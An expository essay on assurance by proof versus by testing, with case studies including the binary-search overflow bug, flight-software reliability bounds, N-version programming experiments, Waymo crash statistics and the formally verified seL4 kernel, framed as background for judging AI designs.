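# Proof and extreme caution as grounds for trusting an AI design

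## Two kinds of claim: every case is covered, or no failure was found

Safety assurance means showing, before people depend on a system, that it will not fail in a way that harms them. Engineers can support this claim with proof or with extreme caution. A proof establishes that a stated kind of failure cannot happen if its premises hold. Extreme caution means repeated review, testing and attack, in practice or in thought, by people or machines trying hard to find a failure. Builders of flight software and operating systems have relied on both. AI designers face the same choice with less evidence, because some AI designs exist only on paper or would be dangerous to test, so confidence in them rests on argument alone.

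The two grounds support claims of different logical form. A coverage guarantee is a proven claim that, given assumptions A, property P holds for every x in class X. A search assurance is a claim that someone examined cases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, chosen by a stated method, and P held in each. A coverage guarantee applies even to cases nobody has examined, while a search assurance applies to them only if we also assume that the examined cases resemble the rest.

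A counterexample is a single case in which the claimed property fails. If one turns up in X, the coverage guarantee was false, and either the proof contains an error or one of the assumptions in A does not hold. The search assurance is still true, because the n cases did pass, but it is no longer useful.

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list, or array, by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. In *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, Bertrand Meyer presents a series of versions and asks whether each is correct. A single array and value can show that a version is wrong, but showing that it is correct takes an argument that covers every array and every value. The first four versions fail on arrays of one or two elements. One loops forever, and another reports a match at position 3 of a two-element array. A handful of tiny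 tests would catch all four, but the fifth version passes such tests and is still wrong.

### The midpoint bug

The fault is in the line that finds the middle, mid = (low + high) / 2, where low and high mark the ends of the range still being searched. The formula is a correct average on paper, but in Java and many other languages an ordinary integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000, the midpoint of 1,550,000,000 would fit, but the sum of 3,100,000,000 is too large to store and wraps round to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program tries to read an element at a negative position and crashes.

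The computer scientist Jon Bentley published an argument for the correctness of binary search in his column *Programming pearls* in 1983, and again in a 1986 book. In *Extra, Extra*, Joshua Bloch (2006) reported that the program Bentley had proved correct and then tested contained the midpoint bug. So did the version Bloch wrote for Java's standard library, which ran for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The sum overflows only when the array has more than about 2³⁰ elements, roughly a billion. Bloch writes that such arrays were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. Ordinary tests missed the bug because they used small arrays, for which the line gives the correct midpoint.

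Bentley's argument was about ideal integers, which have no largest member, and of those it remains true. He had half seen the gap. His column, as Meyer points out, called the proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would show the absence of run-time errors, word overflow among them. Terry Reedy (2009), in a post to a Python mailing list, went further in his defence: Bentley verified pseudocode and then translated it into BASIC, and in the dialect Reedy thinks likely no array could exceed 32,767 elements. On that account the bug arrived later, when programmers carried the same line into languages with bounded integers and room for huge arrays. (Another member of the list had objected that Bentley used C's bounded integers himself.)

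The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already published a remedy in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He remarked that nobody should be surprised when a program proved correct in a perfect world goes wrong on an imperfect machine, and advised programmers to state which properties of the machine's arithmetic their proof needs. For his own example, a program that computes the remainder when a is divided by d, he required exact integer arithmetic from 0 to 2a. Binary search on n elements would need exact integer arithmetic from 0 to 2(n − 1), which 32-bit integers provide only up to n = 2³⁰. Bentley's reasoning was fine except that it lacked this premise. If the premise is added to A, or X is limited to arrays of at most 2³⁰ elements, the old program has a sound coverage guarantee.

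### Trying every case

Two 32-bit inputs make 2⁶⁴ pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion pairs a second, a complete test of the midpoint line would take about 585 years. Only pairs with 0 ≤ low ≤ high can occur in a search, and testing just those would take about 73 years. That would cover one line of code, without varying the array or the value sought. Dijkstra made the same point with a hardware multiplier for 27-bit integers. His university's machine would have needed more than 10,000 years to compute all 2⁵⁴ possible products. At a billion products a second, the job would take seven months, but multipliers now handle larger integers.

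Dijkstra concluded, in a line programmers still quote, that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". The remark has exceptions. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes that a tester who tries every member of a finite set of inputs has shown that none of them fails, and that tests also show whether the program works on the particular inputs tried. In both exceptions the tester has checked every case the claim covers, which is a proof by enumeration. Most programs have far too many cases to check this way, and each of their parts must be extremely reliable. If a program has N components, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, Dijkstra's formula gives the probability that the whole program is right as p multiplied by itself N times. For a thousand components that are each right with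 probability 99.9 per cent, the result is only about 37 per cent.

The midpoint bug escaped even though failing cases are common among pairs of valid positions. Almost exactly half of all pairs with 0 ≤ low ≤ high overflow when added. Fuzzing means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs to make it fail, and a fuzzer that fed random valid positions to the midpoint line alone would hit the bug about every second try. A fuzzer that fed arrays of a few hundred elements to the complete search routine could run for centuries without an overflow, because the bug needs an array of more than a billion elements, which at 32 bits each fills over four gigabytes. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra considers "automatic test case generators", forerunners of the fuzzer, and doubts that they would help much, since sampling can miss whole classes of critical cases.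 Whether fuzzing finds the midpoint bug depends on which inputs it generates, so the number of clean runs is close to worthless without an account of how the searcher chose the inputs.

A long run of successes, checked in order with no gaps, also settles little by itself. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, and those primes can be counted with repetition, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers from 1 up to any limit of 2 or more, those with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count (1 has zero primes, so its count is even). Brent and van de Lune (2011) recount the conjecture's history in *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*. Pólya checked it up to 1,500, and in 1956 Lehmer reached 600,000 without finding a failure. Haselgrove disproved it two years later without exhibiting a counterexample,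 though his proof suggested one near 1.8 × 10³⁶¹. Lehman then found a far smaller one, and in 1980 Tanaka found the smallest, 906,150,257, which is about 1,500 times as far as Lehmer had searched.

In 1942 Ingham had shown that Pólya's conjecture would imply both the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved statement about the zeros of a certain function, and an implausible arithmetical relation among those zeros. This theoretical result cast more doubt on the conjecture than Lehmer's 598,500 further successes removed. *On variants of Pólya's conjecture* (2026) mentions a similar pattern that fails sooner. Counting up through the primes, there are always at least as many that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 as leave remainder 1, until 26,861, where the count for remainder 1 is ahead by one.

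### How a proof reaches untried cases

A proof can cover every case without checking each one separately, by sorting the cases into a few classes and reasoning about each class as a whole. For a program that repeats a step, the usual tool is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first repetition and that each repetition preserves. Meyer likens it to mathematical induction, where one shows that a statement holds for 0 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

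The invariant for binary search is that if the value is in the array, it lies between low and high. This is true at the start, when low and high mark the ends of the array. On each pass, the middle element is smaller than the value, larger than it, or equal to it. If it is smaller, everything to its left is also too small because the array is sorted, so moving low just past the middle cannot discard the value. If it is larger, the same argument applies to moving high just below the middle. If it is equal, the search has succeeded. Every unsuccessful pass shortens the range between low and high, so the loop must end, and if nothing remains in the range, the value is absent. These three cases cover every sorted array, including those nobody will ever build, and every value.

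The argument requires mid to lie between low and high, and overflow can put it outside that range. One of Bloch's repairs is to write mid = low + (high − low) / 2. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference high − low is no larger than high and fits in 32 bits, and adding half of it to low cannot give a result greater than high. This proves for every low and high what would otherwise take 73 years of testing to check.

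### What a formal proof is about

Formal verification means using mathematical logic to prove that a formal model of a system meets a specification, which states exactly what the system must do or must never do. *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, by Marché and Filliâtre, specifies its binary search program in ACSL, a notation for stating what C programs must do. The program must return −1 or a position in the array. If it returns a position, the value being searched for must be at that position. If the array is sorted and the program returns −1, the value must not be in the array.

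The formal model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the proof is about (not an AI model). It specifies, for example, whether integers go on forever or stop at 2³¹ − 1. Marché and Filliâtre kept the old midpoint line and gave the program to a verification tool that accounts for bounded integers. The tool generated a list of statements to prove, and one of them, that the sum does not overflow, could not be proved. Marché and Filliâtre already knew about the bug from Bloch's report, but the failed proof exposed it without anyone building an array of a billion elements.

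Finding a formal proof can take large, fallible software or much human ingenuity, but checking one is simpler. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so users who trust the checker need not trust whoever or whatever found the proof. The checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything assumed correct without proof. For binary search, the trusted base also includes the processor, the memory, and the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions.

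A proof also doesn't cover clerical work, such as copying the verified program onto a page. Meyer verified his program with AutoProof, which checks code without running it, and he warns that he may have made a mistake when copying the text. He seems to have made one in a second printing of the program, which he describes as identical except for the variable names. It starts from 0 and n, whereas the first starts from 1 and n + 1. Given an array of one element, numbered from 1 as in the rest of his tutorial, the second version would try to read position 0, which does not exist.

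No checker can verify that a specification describes what people need. The specification above leaves open which position to return when the value occurs several times, so a clerk who needs a customer's earliest order may get any of that customer's orders from a program that fully meets the specification. The difference between what a specification states and what people need is called the specification gap. Engineers address this gap and the trusted base in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a device that relied on binary search might contain the invariant proof, tests of the compiled program on the actual hardware, and reasons to believe that no array will exceed a given size.

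### Careful thought is also a search

Bentley wrote his original argument for human readers, and that form of argument did not require him to say which integers he meant. Careful thought without a formal proof gives a search assurance, because the thinker considers only the failures they managed to imagine and concludes that none of them would occur. A second reviewer helps to the extent that they imagine different failures, so twenty years of readers who all pictured integers of unlimited size added little to the first.

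Even skilled programmers run into this limit. As a new doctoral student, Bloch watched Bentley dissect a classmate's faulty binary search and learned to attend to invariants, but he later wrote the midpoint bug into Java's library. His published fix for C then relied on behaviour that the 1999 C standard leaves undefined. A reader at Nokia noticed, and Bloch corrected the post in February 2008, twenty months after it appeared. *On the reliability of programs* describes how programmers generally test some cases and persuade themselves by reasoning that the others must work too, and how bugs remain when that reasoning grows too long.

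Machines now do part of that reasoning. In 1983 people did it by hand, and binary search was typical of what anyone could prove, as Meyer recalls at the end of his series in Communications of the ACM. Engineers have scaled the techniques up considerably since then.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

All the coverage guarantees so far have been worst-case guarantees, meaning that P holds for every x in X, however odd x is and whoever chose it. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker: P holds with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε, when x comes from a probability distribution D. One can prove such a guarantee mathematically or estimate the probability from samples. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, judges probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems. Worst-case proofs are hard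 to scale up and need assumptions about the environment, and the participants worried that designers who overestimate the worst case may build systems so cautious that they become less safe. In their account, however, probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about D that may not hold in practice.

Binary search had the second of these problems. For the arrays that people searched in 1986, ε was practically zero. By 2006 the arrays at Google had grown, and the same unchanged program had a different ε. An attacker can change D more abruptly, because anyone free to choose x can choose one that fails. If D stays fixed and nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures, a run of passed tests on random cases from D supports an upper limit on ε, and a lower limit requires more tests.

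## Flight-control software: how much failure-free testing can show

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft, so a software fault can kill everyone on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, wants catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually translate this into a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out what this rate means for a fleet. Over thirty years, 1,000 aircraft each flying some 3,300 hours a year would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each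 aircraft carries many critical systems.

Testing can in principle support a limit this low, but the tests would have to run for an extremely long time.

### The 3/T bound

Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, with no pattern in time. Divide T hours of testing into n very short intervals, each with a probability λT/n of containing a failure. The probability that none of them does is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals shrink. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were above 3/T, a test this long would therefore pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. So after T clean hours an engineer can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 3/T. (The 95 per cent describes the method, which would wrongly pass a worse system at most 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability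 that this particular system meets the limit.)

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T has to be about 3 × 10⁹ hours, which is 342,000 years on one unit or 342 years on a thousand. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more testing, but each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as much.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached similar numbers by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, they calculated that a tester would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

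Debugging doesn't shorten the wait nearly enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Assuming the improvement would continue at the same proportional rate, they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program met the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

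Faster testing can help with slow systems. If a system handles one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 1.3 years. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so the same tester would run no faster than real flight. Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and 10,000 processors that each simulated flight at a hundred times real speed would accumulate 3 × 10⁹ hours in about four months. But the weather, sensors and pilots would be simulated, and testers would need a trustworthy way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

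### Same use, same system

The 3/T bound applies to real flight only if the test inputs resemble real flight inputs in kind and frequency. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

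The program also has to stay the same. Fixing a bug may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failure. A strict tester therefore resets T to zero after every change, and an equally strict AI developer would do the same after retraining a model.

Regulators knew that no available method could measure software errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidelines for certifying avionics software, which for this reason set no numerical limit on such errors. Developers instead had to follow good practice and document it, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also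 states how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

The software may still be very good. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite an analysis of FAA records, done after years of passenger service. It tentatively put failure rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for avionics software whose failures had led to official safety directives, and much lower for systems with no such failures on record.

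### Even odds of as long again

The 3/T bound does not depend on what the engineer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate before the test) and updates it with the result. To represent near-total ignorance, they give every rate from zero upwards the same weight. After T hours without failure, the weight of each rate λ is multiplied by e^(−λT), because higher rates make a failure-free run less likely. Rescaling the weights to total 1 gives a probability density of T·e^(−λT) at λ.

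A program with rate λ survives t more hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the updated density gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · T·e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t), with λ running from zero to infinity.

When t equals T, the result is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. A 95 per cent chance of t more hours without failure requires 19t failure-free hours first. The Bayesian result agrees with the 3/T bound, because the updated density gives a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, to failure rates above 3/T.

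Littlewood and Strigini concede that their ignorant observer is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. So they worked out what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their solutions, the observer already puts that chance at 46 per cent. Testing raises it only to 50 per cent, so nearly all the observer's confidence comes from the initial belief, which needs a separate justification.

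### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Redundancy seemed to offer a way to show high reliability with less testing. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority result. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input a second, this is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing each program would take only about three million failure-free inputs, or 35 days. If the failures are not independent, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

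Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results for every case. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

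Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of these cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

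Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent for ideal numbers but can disagree for numbers of limited precision, so the four had independently made the sort of error that produced the midpoint bug. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

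Programs written independently for the same problem can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in a thousand is hard, that each program gets a hard input wrong with probability 0.7, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.0007 of all inputs, which matches the average in the experiment. Two given programs would fail together on 0.7 × 0.7 of the hard inputs, or about one input in two thousand overall. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only about one input in two million. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as a reason to expect dependent failures in general.

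Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the experiment measured casual classroom work and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, the two experimenters responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that a NASA group had since tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one used at UCLA, and had also rejected independence. They stressed that they had concluded only that independence failed for their problem and that reliability estimates that assume it may be too optimistic.

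Diversity did help. Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three that voted together, an improvement by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the expected factor would have been more than 600. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence of some gain from diversity but no agreement about its size, so an assessor cannot say how reliable a particular system of this kind is.

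Further experiments can't establish that programs fail independently when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and in which two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. A tester who took this as evidence of independence would claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour when the true rate was 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times as high. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models now write programs cheaply and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again, so the old objection to the cost has weakened. They will still have to measure how often those versions fail together.

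### The probability that a program is perfect

An assessor can ask how likely a program is never to fail, rather than how often it fails. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call a program perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is and raise that estimate as the program completes more runs without failing.

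This lets reasoning and testing support each other in a two-channel system, such as a reactor protection system where either channel can shut the reactor down. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) suppose that channel A is conventional software that presumably has faults, and that channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand (an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down). This can't happen if B is perfect, and a cautious assessor assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure on a demand is therefore at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², the product is 10⁻⁶.

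Multiplying is legitimate here because whether B is perfect doesn't change between easy and hard demands. Knight and Leveson showed that multiplying two failure rates isn't legitimate. But the assessor's two estimates may be linked, since someone who discovers that the specification was written carelessly should trust both channels less.

Testing can establish the figure for A. By the 3/T bound, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand takes 30,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that 10⁻⁴ was the original requirement for the main software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor, and that the regulator later accepted 10⁻³, which takes 3,000.

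For B, suppose that an assessor starts with a probability of 0.9 that the program is perfect, and believes that if it isn't, it fails on one demand in 10,000. A perfect program passes n demands for certain, and a flawed one passes them all with probability (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule,

P(perfect after n clean demands) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ).

After 10,000 failure-free demands, the power is about 0.37 and the probability of perfection is about 0.96. After 46,000, the power has fallen to 0.01 and the probability of perfection is about 0.999. The assessor can then give the program at least a 99.9 per cent chance of handling the next million demands without failure. An observer who started with no knowledge of the program and watched the same 46,000 demands would put that chance at about 4 per cent.

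Most of that difference comes from the two assumptions at the start. Completing 46,000 demands without a failure is strong evidence only against a program that would fail about once in 10,000. If a flawed program would fail three times in a million demands, the same result raises the probability of perfection from 0.90 to just 0.91, and the chance of a failure in the next million demands is about 8 per cent. A careful assessor therefore has to consider flaws that rarely cause failures, as well as those that testing would probably expose.

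The source of the 0.9 is in dispute, and one candidate is a track record. Rushby, in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, suggests treating the probability of perfection as the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini had already examined this kind of argument. If an assessor knows only that a method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would give 0.9. But nobody can observe that eight earlier programs were perfect, only that they haven't failed yet, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure whether a new program is similar enough to the old ones to count as another trial. They also remark that software engineering has a long history of making strong claims for methods on little evidence.

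A proof is more promising, particularly for small programs, although it leaves the trusted base unproved and the specification gap open. Because of that gap, Rushby measures perfection against the critical claims in a system's safety case rather than its specification. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Substantial programs have since been proved with machine-checked proofs, and the record of those programs in use is better evidence for a prior than anything available in 1993.

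A justified 0.9 probability that a program is perfect would be very useful. The aviation target leaves about a 10 per cent chance of one catastrophic failure in the life of a fleet, and such a program would do at least as well before anyone had tested it. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives the chance of no failures over a lifetime as one of two assessment problems that such claims may make easier.

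### Driverless miles

Driverless cars have a much weaker target than airliners, because they are compared with human drivers. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same bound to these cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

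Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has now almost driven that far. The mileage it lists for five areas adds up to 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo says that over this distance its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones.

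For serious injuries this is strong evidence. After three failures, the 3 in the 3/T bound becomes about 7.75, so with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is at most about 13 per cent of the human benchmark. Luck can't explain the gap, but an error in the benchmark could explain part of it, because Waymo has to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same streets. That estimate would have to be more than seven times too high to remove the advantage.

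The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so the comparison gives no separate death rate. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human average. If each of the three serious crashes had killed one person, the limit would be about 2.9. Showing that the cars are half as deadly as the human average would take 550 million miles without a death.

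The American average also covers rural highways and other roads that these cars seldom or never use. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results don't carry over to a snowbound village or a city it hasn't mapped.

The total also combines several years of driving by different versions of the software. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, which leaves at most about 51 million for April to June. A version introduced at the start of April could have driven no more than that by the end of June. Over the same distance, average drivers would have had about eleven serious crashes, enough for a useful comparison, but only about 0.6 deaths would be expected.

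## The seL4 kernel and other proved programs: what the proofs cover and where bugs were found

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults.

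seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only what requires full privilege. It protects each program's memory, switches the processor between threads (separate strands of running program), passes messages and handles signals from devices. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run as ordinary programs, and the kernel keeps them apart. In 2009 this took about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, the human-readable form of machine instructions. On 29 July of that year a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales finished a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires. To the knowledge of Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, nobody had done this before for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

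### Proof by refinement

A detailed description of a system refines a more abstract one if the abstract one allows everything the detailed system can do. The seL4 team wrote three descriptions of the kernel at different levels of detail and proved that the most detailed refines the middle one, which refines the most abstract. They wrote the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof.

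The top layer, the abstract specification, is 4,900 lines long and describes what each kernel operation does but not how. For scheduling, for example, the kernel picks any thread that is ready to run, or else an idle thread that does nothing. The middle layer, the executable specification, specifies the method. To schedule a thread, the kernel searches a set of queues from highest to lowest priority, and threads of equal priority take turns. The team first wrote this layer as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into 13,000 lines of Isabelle. The bottom layer is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand to make it fast.

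Readers don't have to trust the translation from Haskell, because the finished system doesn't run the Haskell prototype. They do have to trust the translation of the C code into Isabelle, so the team modelled C closely, including how numbers and data structures are laid out in memory. Even the abstract specification mostly uses 32-bit machine words instead of ideal integers, so the model includes the limit on integer size that Bentley's argument left out.

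The team proved refinement by forward simulation. Let s be a state of the detailed system and σ a state of the abstract one, and let R(s, σ) mean that the two match. They had to show that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the detailed system can step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. If the two systems start in matching states, then by induction every run of the detailed system matches a run that the specification allows.

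In the scheduling example, suppose the C code picks thread 7. The abstract specification allows any ready thread, so the prover has to show that thread 7 is ready. But the C code finds threads through its queues, which duplicate information the kernel keeps elsewhere, so the two copies must always agree. This is an invariant, like the one for binary search, but it covers the entire kernel. Every operation has to preserve it, including those that have nothing to do with scheduling. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and proving them took 80 per cent of the work in the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

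The result is two short theorems, one showing that the executable specification refines the abstract one and the other that the C code refines the executable one. Together they imply that the C code refines the abstract specification. The model lets user programs do anything to the parts of the machine they can reach, so the theorems hold even when those programs are buggy or malicious. The theorems also imply that the kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer and never loops forever, if the assumptions hold.

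Nobody can leave a function out of the seL4 proof by accident. In the seL4 forum thread *Which code is verified?*, a developer explains that the prover starts from the kernel's entry points and follows every call. Each function it reaches must have either a proof or an explicit assumption, or the whole proof fails.

### What it cost and what it found

The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into reusable tools and libraries. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates this as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues thought that a team using their methods could prove a similar kernel in six person-years.

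They also argued that conventional certification to a high standard would have cost more, at $10,000 a line or $87 million in total, and given less assurance. *Proof Statistics*, published by the same research group, Trustworthy Systems, puts the rule of thumb for such certification at $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million in total. Whether proof is cheaper depends heavily on which figure is right.

According to Heiser, the effort of proving a program correct grows with the square of the size of its specification, so a specification ten times as large would take a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years at the original rate. Dividing a program into independent modules helps, but a microkernel's functions depend on one another too much for that.

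Changes also take a lot of work, though less than under testing, where a change resets the count of failure-free hours to zero. The team took a day to write a system call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to adjust the proof. A new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort.

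By the time the team began to verify the C code in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and programmers had started to move it to another processor. Those activities had exposed 16 defects, and the proof exposed another 144. These counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because nobody had run a serious testing campaign. But many of the 144 were ordinary slips, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one of them, the interrupt controller used 0xFF to signal that no device needed attention, but one line of the kernel checked for zero.

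The earlier step, from the abstract to the executable specification, had already led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them in response to design bugs. Some operations failed to check what a user program sent them, and others relied on conditions that did not always hold. Trying to prove the kernel correct was therefore also a thorough search for failures, and it removed faults from the specifications as well as from the code.

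### Security properties and machine code

The seL4 team compiled the kernel's C code with GCC, which itself has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and in 2009 they assumed that it worked correctly. They have since removed this assumption for some processors by checking the compiler's output. *Assembly Refinement Proof*, the project's notes on this step, describes a proof in Isabelle that an exported description of the kernel's behaviour is faithful to the C code. A separate set of tools then proves that the compiled program refines that description. The tools must be rerun for every new build, and their proofs don't cover GCC's output for any other program. According to the notes, the work is still changing and the Isabelle proof may be incomplete at times.

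The team also proved properties of the specification itself. In a correctly configured system, the kernel stops a program from changing data without permission (integrity), taking resources away from other programs (availability) or learning their secrets (confidentiality). These properties hold for the C code too, because it refines the specification. The proofs reduce the specification gap but do not eliminate it.

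All these results apply to particular configurations, meaning a given processor with given options. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, shows in *Verified Configurations* how much the proofs vary. A 32-bit Arm configuration for one circuit board has proofs of functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and the compiled code. The configuration for 64-bit Intel-type processors has only a proof of functional correctness.

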